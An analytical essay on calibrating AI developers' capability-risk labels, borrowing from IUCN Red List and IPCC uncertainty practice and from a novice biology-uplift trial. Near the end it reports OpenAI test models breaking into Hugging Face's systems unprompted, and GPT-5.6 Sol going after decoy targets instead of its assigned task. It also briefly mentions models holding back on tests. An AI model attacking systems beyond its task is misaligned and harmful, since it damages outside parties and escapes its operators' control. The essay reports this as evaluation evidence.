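Conservation biologists have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of Threatened Species sorts species into categories ranging from Least Concern to Extinct, and many of the cut-offs are numerical. For example, if the causes of a decline may be continuing, a species can qualify as Vulnerable when its population has fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The threshold is 50% for Endangered and 80% for Critically Endangered.

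Whenever assessors move a species to another category, they record whether the change is genuine. A change is genuine only if the species itself is doing better or worse. Other changes happen because assessors get better information, the criteria are revised, an earlier mistake is corrected, or taxonomists split one species into two. These reasons cover most of the five listed above.

The snow leopard moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2017 because assessors concluded that the earlier population count was wrong, not because the species had recovered. The criterion they had used for the Endangered listing requires fewer than 2,500 mature animals, and the new assessment estimated roughly 2,700 to 3,400. IUCN recorded the change as non-genuine, so anyone studying trends knows not to count it as an improvement.

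Totals alone can mislead in the same way. In March 2025 the Red List covered 169,420 species, of which 47,187 were threatened with extinction. In the October 2025 update it covered 172,620, of which 48,646 were threatened. The number of threatened species rose by 1,459 in seven months, but IUCN had also added 3,200 species to the list, some of which had presumably been threatened for years before anyone assessed them.

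The Red List Index is designed to avoid this. It follows a fixed group of species, such as all birds, and gives each category a weight *W*: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. For *N* species, the index is

index = 1 − (sum of *W*) / (5 × *N*)

An index value of 1 means that every species is of Least Concern, and 0 means that all are extinct. The October 2025 update moved the hooded seal from Vulnerable to Endangered, and the bearded seal and harp seal from Least Concern to Near Threatened, largely because Arctic sea ice is disappearing. An index of just these three seals would fall from 1 − 2/15, or 0.87, to 1 − 5/15, or 0.67.

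Suppose a later survey showed that the harp seal had been Near Threatened all along. IUCN would correct the earlier category, so the index would start at 1 − 3/15, or 0.80, and fall to 0.67. The trend would then show only genuine changes. Anthropic did something similar when it restated its February rating for biology.

IUCN also requires a recovered species to stay clear of the criteria for its old category for five years before assessors can move it to a less serious one. If the old category was a mistake, they can change it at once. Five years would be far too long for AI models, but a developer could wait for one more round of testing before removing a warning label, unless it can show that the label was wrong from the start.

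The comparison with AI has limits. IUCN reassesses the same species each time, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. IUCN also gains nothing commercially by calling a species safe. If AI developers marked their own changes "genuine" or "non-genuine", readers would have to trust them on the very point in dispute. IUCN's current categories and criteria have been in force since 2001, while Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. An AI tracker would need to correct old labels far more often.

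### Re-rating old and new models

The most direct way to separate the effect of new rules on a label from the effect of a new model is to rate both models under both sets of rules. Two of those four ratings are known for Google DeepMind's weapons alert.

| | Framework version 2 | Framework version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold met | ? |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ? | Alert threshold not met |

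Reading down a column shows the effect of the model, and reading across a row shows the effect of the rules. If Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert and Deep Think wouldn't set off the new one, the new rules explain the whole change. If Gemini 3 Pro would have stayed below the old alert and Deep Think would still set off the new one, the difference between the models explains it. Gemini 3 Pro's higher biology scores make the first explanation more likely but don't prove it, because the alert also drew on expert judgment.

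The whole table can be filled in for Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, though one entry is an inference and another is uncertain.

| | "Significantly help" (version 3.0) | "Functionally substitute" (since version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not reached | Almost certainly not reached |
| Models in the August 2026 report | Possibly reached | Not reached |

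In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced attackers produce new weapons. A model that can't help such people presumably can't replace their experts either. By August, the company thought its models might provide significant uplift, which is close to what the old wording described. However, the old wording required weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas the current threshold starts at damage about as bad as COVID-19. The rewrite lowered the damage requirement but made another part of the threshold harder to meet.

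The left-hand column of this table suggests that the models became considerably more useful to an attacker over the six months. The published ratings, which are in opposite corners of the table, don't show this because both are "not reached". Re-rating can therefore reveal a real change in the models that the labels miss, and it can also show when a label changed because the rules did.

Sometimes the table has no single answer to how much each cause contributed. Number the labels 0 for no alert, 1 for an alert and 2 for the CCL, and suppose the full Google DeepMind table turned out like this:

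| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro is rated one step above Deep Think under the old rules and level with it under the new ones, because the rewrite lowers Deep Think's rating by one step and Gemini 3 Pro's by two. A developer that published only the ratings under the new rules could truthfully report that its new model was no more dangerous by its current standards. It would be better to publish all four ratings, so readers can see that the new rules give the same rating to two models that the old rules rated differently.

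The table isolates the effect of the rules only if everything else stays the same. One panel should give all four ratings, in random order, so that a change of raters doesn't affect the comparison. Both models should get the same tests, tools and number of attempts, and the panel should measure uplift against the same comparison point. If the new rules deliberately change the comparison point, a second table can vary that alone.

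Re-rating a model under new rules takes less extra work than it seems. Most of the work in an assessment is running the tests and expert trials, and the panel can reuse those results and repeat only the judgment. Older models are harder to re-rate, because the developer may have tested them with weaker tools or dropped the tests since. For example, Google DeepMind had retired several of its older cybersecurity tests by the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, because they added little to the main one. A developer can avoid most of this trouble by re-rating the last model when it changes the rules, while that model is still in use and the people who wrote the old wording can still explain what they meant.

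## How the IPCC rates confidence and likelihood, and whether AI labels could do the same

Anthropic moved a risk rating from "very low" to "low" without publishing a definition of either term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has given such terms fixed meanings since its third assessment in 2001. It has rated thousands of findings this way, and psychologists have tested whether readers understand the ratings. AI developers considering the same approach can therefore see how well it has worked.

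### How an IPCC finding gets its rating

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates confidence from likelihood, which AI labels often combine. Confidence is how sure a report's authors are that a finding is valid. Likelihood is the probability of a particular outcome, such as more than half a metre of sea-level rise by 2100.

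To reach a confidence level, authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately grade the agreement as low, medium or high. On the resulting three-by-three grid, confidence rises from limited evidence and low agreement to robust evidence and high agreement. The authors then choose one of five levels, from very low to very high. The grid only guides this choice, so two teams can give the same pair of grades and still choose different confidence levels.

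The IPCC assigns a probability range to each likelihood term. The main terms are "virtually certain" (99–100%), "very likely" (90–100%), "likely" (66–100%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%), "unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", but authors should choose the most informative wording. They can base the probability on statistics, models or a survey of experts.

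How much the authors know determines which scale they use:

| What the authors know | What they should publish |
|---|---|
| They understand the process poorly or can't measure it | The evidence and agreement grades only |
| The direction of a change, or its rough size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise the two grades |
| A range of values | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
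| The probability of an event | A likelihood, backed by high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution itself, backed by high or very high confidence |

Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. In AI capability ratings, by contrast, "cannot rule out" can describe either a borderline result or a lack of testing.

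Each rating also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the rating. The passage may also explain the authors' standard of evidence, their assumptions and how they reconciled conflicting studies. Someone who doubts a rating in the summary can look up the passage and dispute a specific step in the reasoning.

The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that they stay too close to earlier estimates. It suggests that each author write down a private assessment before the group discusses the finding. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do the same with almost no extra work.

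The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment so that the results would be comparable with those of the fifth. The seventh is now under way, and the IPCC invited experts to review the first draft of its physical science volume between August and October (IPCC, 2026).

### One finding in four reports

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north and helps keep north-western Europe mild. The IPCC has repeatedly rated the chance that the AMOC will collapse this century.

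| Report | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2007 | A large abrupt change is very unlikely |
| 2013 | A collapse is very unlikely (high confidence) |
| 2019 | A collapse is very unlikely (medium confidence) |
| 2021 | Medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100 |

For the 2013 rating, the IPCC first defined the event as an abrupt transition or collapse within the twenty-first century, under the emissions scenarios its report considered. The evidence came largely from climate models, which projected that the circulation would weaken by about 11% in the lowest-emission scenario and 34% in the highest. None of the main models showed it collapsing before 2100. With several models in agreement, the IPCC had high confidence and put the probability below 10%. It could have left out "high confidence", because a likelihood given without a confidence level implies it.

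But the models all left out the extra meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet. Their agreement couldn't correct for this, just as five raters who all test the public version of an AI model can't correct one another. In 2021 the IPCC noted that unexpected meltwater from Greenland might trigger a collapse. It also dropped the likelihood term and kept only medium confidence that there would be no collapse.

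Readers can therefore tell from the wording that the IPCC had become less sure of its finding but had not said that a collapse was more probable. A single label such as "low risk" would either have stayed the same throughout or have risen without explanation, as Anthropic's did.

The 2019 wording doesn't fit the guidance well, since a probability for a single event should be given only with at least high confidence. It is still more informative than the probability or the confidence level alone, because it gives a best estimate and warns readers not to rely on it too much.

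### How consistently authors apply the rules

In 2010 the world's science academies reviewed the IPCC's procedures after critics found errors in its previous assessment. Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010) reports that the academies judged the process a success overall but found that it needed stronger procedures and more transparency.

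InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) objected that some IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, and that some of these statements were too vague to refute easily. AI labels carry the same risk. A developer can be very confident that a model "could provide some assistance" to an attacker, because almost any result would fit that claim.

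At the time, IPCC confidence levels also stood for odds, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. Under the guidance that followed the review, confidence levels no longer stood for odds, and authors were to grade the evidence and agreement first.

The IPCC's rating system hasn't made authors consistent. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked scientists working on the sixth assessment what range of probabilities they took combinations such as "likely" with "high confidence" to mean. They then checked whether each answer fell entirely within the IPCC's own range.

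| Combination | Answers within the IPCC range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This scoring is strict. Someone who thought "likely" meant 60–90% got no credit, because 60% is below the 66% minimum. The guidance also has no rule for how medium confidence should affect a probability range, so authors who widened the range weren't necessarily being careless. But that gap doesn't explain the results for high confidence, where at least half of the IPCC authors' answers didn't match the published definitions.

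IPCC authors' use of the guidance varies by field. In the same survey, 81% of the physical scientists reported following the guidance on confidence always or very often, compared with 50% of the engineers. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others regarded confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a probability estimate. An AI developer's cybersecurity and biology teams could easily differ in the same way.

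IPCC reports also use likelihood terms unevenly. In the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms found in the chapters, and that chapter also had an unusually large share of the report's physical scientists. By 2019, some summaries used almost no likelihood terms. In the summary of the report on oceans and ice, 98.5% of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels.

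Authors also choose which findings reach the summary. Low-certainty findings are fairly common in the chapters but rare in the summaries, which have little space and need government approval. One author expected governments to ask why they were being told about things scientists didn't know. Omitting these findings is understandable in a summary of climate science, but it would be a bad practice for AI developers to copy, because their uncertain findings are often about models close to a threshold.

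ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) reports that confidence averaged "medium" in the IPCC chapters it examined, and that the most and least certain categories always made up less than 8% of ratings. The post describes this as too cautious, but the ratings might accurately reflect the science. Counting the labels can't show which explanation is right.

### What readers think the words mean

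An author who uses labels consistently can still be misunderstood if readers give them other meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, who read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind.

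Some volunteers saw only the words, and others could also click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the text. The table below sorts the groups into two categories, those with numbers in the text and those without.

| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
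| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Putting numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The separate table of definitions helped less, even though it was one click away.

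The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. The researchers rewrote some sentences to balance the terms, which left a few with double negatives. One said it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number for a low-probability term.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that confirmed the general pattern, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when the numbers were included. Including the numbers is a useful improvement that takes only a few extra characters,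 but most readers still misunderstood the terms.

The definitions may be part of the problem. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) used American readers' interpretations of the terms to work out better ranges. With the paper's preferred method, "very likely" became 75–100% and "likely" became 40–75%, so for these readers an outcome could be "likely" with a chance below 50%.

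Ho and colleagues then tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences. The new ranges contained 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of this gain is automatic. The new range for "very likely" is two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's, so it is bound to include more estimates, but it also gives the reader less information.

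Two phrases that convey the same probability can give readers different impressions of whether scientists agree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Both groups took this to mean a probability of roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility".

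"Unlikely" directs attention to the reasons something might not happen, while "a small possibility" directs it to the reasons it might. An AI developer with a 20% estimate could write either "Heron is unlikely to have reached the threshold" or "there is a small possibility that Heron has reached the threshold", and readers may well find the first more reassuring. The guidance for IPCC authors recommends considering both versions of such a statement, for example the chance of dying and the chance of surviving.

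### Intelligence estimates and burning embers

US intelligence analysts have their own scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for their reports. The scale's ranges differ from those used by the IPCC and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | Ho and colleagues' American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
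| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Below 10% | 0–15% |

An 87% probability is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the one US analysts use, while the British scale has no term for 85–90%. Training doesn't ensure that analysts follow their organisation's scale. When Ho and colleagues asked 27 British analysts what the terms meant, only 56% of their judgments fell within their organisation's ranges. If each AI developer published its own definitions, readers would have to learn several scales, so a shared one would be much better.

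The US ranges meet without overlapping, which makes it easier to decide which term applies. ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. The IPCC often does this. The surveys of IPCC authors suggest that the concern about confusion is reasonable, but stating the two in separate sentences would solve the problem and keep both.

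The IPCC's "burning embers" may suit AI thresholds better than its likelihood terms do. These coloured bars show how a type of risk grows as the planet warms, from white (undetectable) through yellow (moderate) and red (high) to purple (very high). IPCC authors have to decide at what temperature each colour changes to the next, much as AI developers have to decide how capable a model must be to get the next label.

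When the diagrams first appeared in 2001, author teams placed these transitions by discussion, and readers couldn't reconstruct how they had done it. For its 2019 report on climate change and land, the IPCC used structured expert elicitation. Experts first individually estimated where each transition began and ended. They then compared their estimates, discussed the reasons for any differences and settled on a final range.

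The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts published the results in a form that AI developers could copy. For especially vulnerable ecosystems and communities, such as coral reefs, it put the transition from high to very high risk at 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 1.2 to 2.0°C and high confidence. The range reflects the lack of an exact temperature at which the risk changes category. Google DeepMind could describe a Critical Capability Level (CCL) in the same way, by publishing the range of test results over which its experts think a model crosses the CCL.

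### Rewriting Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity label

Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the cybersecurity CCL largely because the model solved none of 13 challenges that simulated whole attacks. The company would have to choose the solve rate at which a model reaches the CCL before it could put this finding in the IPCC's terms.

Suppose that, before the test, every solve rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible. After 13 failures, the probability that the model's true solve rate is below *r* is

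1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁴

The exponent is 14 rather than 13 because the starting assumption counts as one extra failure here. The same 13 failures then support four different terms, depending on where the CCL lies:

| Solve rate at which a model reaches the CCL | Probability that Gemini 3 Pro is below it | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Virtually certain |
| 20% | 96% | Very likely |
| 10% | 77% | Likely |
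| 5% | 51% | About as likely as not |

If the company's experts chose 20%, the label might look like this:

| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With web search and 75 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 3 Pro can solve fewer than 20% of whole-attack challenges like those in the newer test set |
| Likelihood | Very likely (about 96%), assuming that the 13 challenges are a fair sample and the model was trying |
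| Evidence | Limited. The model solved none of 13 challenges in a preliminary test by its own developer, though it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that covered single steps of an attack |
| Agreement | Unknown. The company published its experts' decision but not their separate judgments |
| What would change the rating | One success in the 13 challenges would lower the probability to 80% ("likely"), and two would lower it to 55%. Better tools, or signs that the model had held back, would call for a new test |

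This is longer than "CCL not reached", but it would fit on half a page, and a critic could dispute any row, for example by arguing that a model is already dangerous if it can solve 5% of the challenges, or that real networks are easier to break into than simulated ones.

An IPCC author would probably object to the likelihood row. Under the IPCC guidance, authors should have at least high confidence before giving the probability of an event, and limited evidence with unknown agreement doesn't support high confidence. The row avoids this problem by stating its assumptions and giving a probability that applies only if they hold. For the broader claim that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't give attackers enough help to reach the CCL, the company should publish only the evidence and agreement grades until an outside team has run its own challenges and several experts have separately judged the results.

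The starting assumption is also a judgment. Someone who started out thinking low solve rates were more plausible than high ones would get a probability above 96% from the same failures. A traceable account would have to explain the assumption, and readers could then substitute their own.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described uncertainty and disagreement in ordinary prose, without a table of defined terms. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that resembles the IPCC in some ways. The Assembly asked the panel for an annual summary report but didn't prescribe a scale for uncertainty. Either group would be well suited to develop a scale that all AI developers could use.

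### Objections

Weather forecasters can put the chance of rain at 30% because they have records of thousands of similar days. When no such records exist, the IPCC's rules allow authors to use expert judgment, as long as they explain the basis for it. The IPCC gave a probability for the Atlantic circulation collapsing under human-made warming, for example, though it has no record of that happening. Expert judgment could also support a probability that the next AI model will reach a weapons threshold, though the figure may seem like a guess because nobody has records of thousands of earlier cases.

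The comparison is limited because climate scientists also have physical models that they can check against past climates. AI evaluators have no equivalent for converting a test score into the chance of a real attack. They can reasonably give probabilities for narrow claims about what a model can do, as in the Gemini example. For claims about catastrophic harm, they will often be able to justify only the evidence and agreement grades.

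Speed is a more practical problem. The IPCC publishes its full assessments every five to seven years, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and when governments met in Bangkok in March 2026, the IPCC reported that they still hadn't formally agreed on the cycle's timeline.

IPCC reports are slow mostly because they involve reviewing a huge literature, going through several rounds of comments and getting governments to approve the text. Adding "very likely (90–100%)" to a finding takes almost no time. However, IPCC authors who worked on the 2019 reports, which had shorter schedules than the full assessments, blamed time pressure for much of their inconsistent wording. Some chapter teams left the uncertainty terms until the end. AI developers work to even tighter deadlines and will probably make the same mistakes unless they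 write the claim and choose the cut-offs before the test results arrive.

The IPCC's experience also suggests that definitions should change much less often than ratings do. The IPCC has revised its view of the Atlantic circulation twice since 2013 while using the same guidance, so readers can compare the three statements. Anthropic reworded several of its thresholds within a few months in 2026, which made its ratings much harder to compare.

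The IPCC's approach is less help with the problem of developers rating their own models. IPCC authors don't sell what they rate, and outside experts can register to review the drafts. Calibrated language can't replace that independence. A developer whose experts think the probability is 11% could publish 9% and call the outcome "very unlikely", and nobody outside the company would know.

A published probability would at least give critics a definite claim to challenge, but they would also need the evidence behind it. The IPCC mostly assesses published research that readers can look up, whereas the evidence behind an AI rating may be confidential or useful to an attacker. An outside reviewer with access to the private evidence could assign the evidence and agreement grades, and the developer could publish them alongside its own probability.

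Finally, numbers might make a rough judgment look exact. The IPCC addresses this by using broad ranges with deliberately fuzzy edges and narrowing them only when the evidence allows. Readers seem to notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues gave people narrower numerical ranges for "very likely", the range that people considered possible shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. A developer that published too narrow a range would therefore probably mislead its readers.

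If a developer leaves out the numbers, readers supply their own. A developer may write "likely" to avoid committing to 70%, but one reader will take it to mean 50% and another 90%, and both may think they have understood the company correctly.

The IPCC's scale is too coarse for the most serious AI risks. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. Suppose one developer estimates a 0.9% chance that its model will cause a catastrophe with a million deaths, and another estimates a 0.001% chance for its own model. Both would use the same term, although the expected number of deaths is 9,000 in the first case and 10 in the second. A scale for AI risk would need further steps below 1%, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Developers would then have to show that their evidence can distinguish between such small probabilities, and the IPCC's experience offers little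 guidance on this.

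## Whether labels match later evidence

Raters can agree on a label, use published definitions and still be wrong about the model. Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to check ratings of catastrophic abilities.

A capability threshold describes what someone who wanted to cause harm could do with a model. Once a developer rates a model High, it adds safeguards meant to stop anyone from using that ability. If nobody then makes a weapon with the model, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have had the ability. A rating that is too low is easier to discover, because a model rated "not reached" usually has weaker safeguards. Even an attack might not show whether the rating was right, since investigators would have to establish that the attacker used the model and couldn't have managed without it.

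The harms are also so rare that their absence proves very little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of synthetic DNA also adopted certain safeguards.

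If someone puts the probability that AI has this ability at 50%, then by the experts' figures, ten years without an epidemic would lower it only to 48%. With the safeguards in place, it would stay at almost 50%.

### A trial with 153 novices

Testing the ability directly, with harmless materials, is more informative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest attempt so far, a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

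Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The table shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so a figure above 1 means the people with AI succeeded more often.

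| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

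The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But that was the only significant result among a dozen comparisons of success rates, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

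People with AI also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and 21 of those steps had a higher completion rate in the AI group. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the trial implies for the labels of 2025

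The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had given a "cannot rule out" designation in May 2025. Later results can show whether such a designation would still be reasonable, although they can't prove it wrong.

Imagine that a developer considers only two possibilities, that AI triples a novice's odds of success or that it makes no difference, and gives the tripling a 30% chance. If AI does triple the odds, a trial like this one has a 27% chance of finding no significant difference. If AI makes no difference, the chance is at least 95%. After such a finding, the probability of a tripling is

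0.3 × 0.27 / (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

Birch, the imaginary developer with a 20% cut-off, would now change its label to "not reached", while Alder, with its 5% cut-off, would still say "cannot rule out". The trial should therefore have made both less worried, but it didn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

The interval's upper end of 2.62 is also just below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic's analysts had considered acceptable, but the two figures can't safely be compared. Anthropic's figure came from scores for written plans to acquire a weapon, while the trial counted people who completed physical tasks. The trial also didn't test Opus 4 alone. Participants could switch between companies' models, and Claude models accounted for only about a quarter of the text that the AI group generated.

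In absolute terms, AI could have lowered the success rate by 9.9 percentage points or raised it by 6.9. An increase of 6.9 points would mean 69 more successes per thousand novices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", so it is unclear whether 69 would be enough.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High label in July 2025, while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 among the models that participants used, but not ChatGPT agent, so the trial's result is only indirect evidence about that label. The result is still consistent with OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence of the ability.

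For all of these models, the trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project or spread a virus.

This is the same Panoplia Laboratories trial that Google DeepMind considered when it rated Gemini 3 Pro. One of the researchers confirms in a post for METR (2026) that Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, used to be called Panoplia. The funding from the Frontier Model Forum also matches. The early results helped Google DeepMind choose Gemini 3 Pro's label, so the final results aren't an independent check on it.

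The evidence was also soon out of date. According to the METR post, developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and provide little evidence about the labels of models released since.

### Evidence in the other direction

AI looks much more dangerous in biology when people work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could let people with limited training perform at or above expert level. Even without a human user, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

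These results don't contradict the trial. A novice who gets good advice may still contaminate the cells, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models also gave poor advice on some tasks, and often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, the only one in which the AI group had a lower success rate.

A rating can depend on which result the rater treats as closer to the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who would have to do the work in a laboratory, so the trial tests it better. The computer-based results matter more for attackers who already have laboratory skills and need help with planning.

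The trial may also have underestimated how much AI can help a determined novice. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of a failing experiment. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. If participants got less help than the models could have given, the cause was probably how they used the models rather than how much.

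*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, without human direction. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family of models that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The incident supports that label, since High covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It doesn't show whether the model was Critical, because that would depend on how hardened Hugging Face's systems were.

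The incident is weaker evidence about the risk to the public from the released model. OpenAI believes, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Capability ratings also don't measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI later set up decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra has the higher capability rating but seems less likely to cause this kind of incident, so counting incidents under each label would be a poor way to check the labels.

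### Scoring a label as a forecast

A developer can make a label checkable by attaching a probability to something that outsiders will be able to observe by a set date. The event should be a demonstration of the ability, with safeguards off, rather than a catastrophe. The Brier score then measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the published probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Here are three made-up labels, including one for a third imaginary model, Plover.

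| Label | Observable test | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: "High" in biology | By the end of 2027, a trial with 500 novices finds that at least twice as many succeed with Heron as with the internet alone | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Egret: "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | By June 2027, Egret breaks out of a named browser in an outside team's test, without human help | 30% | No | 0.09 |
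| Plover: "not reached" in AI research | By June 2027, Plover completes half of a fixed set of month-long research projects | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.1325 / 3, or about 0.04, which is very good. If Plover had completed the projects, its squared error would have been 0.95², or about 0.90, and the average would have been 0.34, worse than answering 50% each time. Because one outcome can change the average this much, three labels are too few to judge a developer by.

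One confident mistake can have a large effect on an average score, even over a long record. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), expert forecasters answered 157 questions with a median Brier score of 0.02 but a mean of 0.16, because they did extremely well on the typical question and much worse on some others. Publishing every forecast would let readers see whether a developer's bad score came from one surprise or from repeated errors.

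A developer also gets its best expected Brier score by publishing the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 30%, it can expect a score of 0.21 by publishing 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by publishing 10% to look safer. This small penalty may not outweigh the commercial appeal of a low number.

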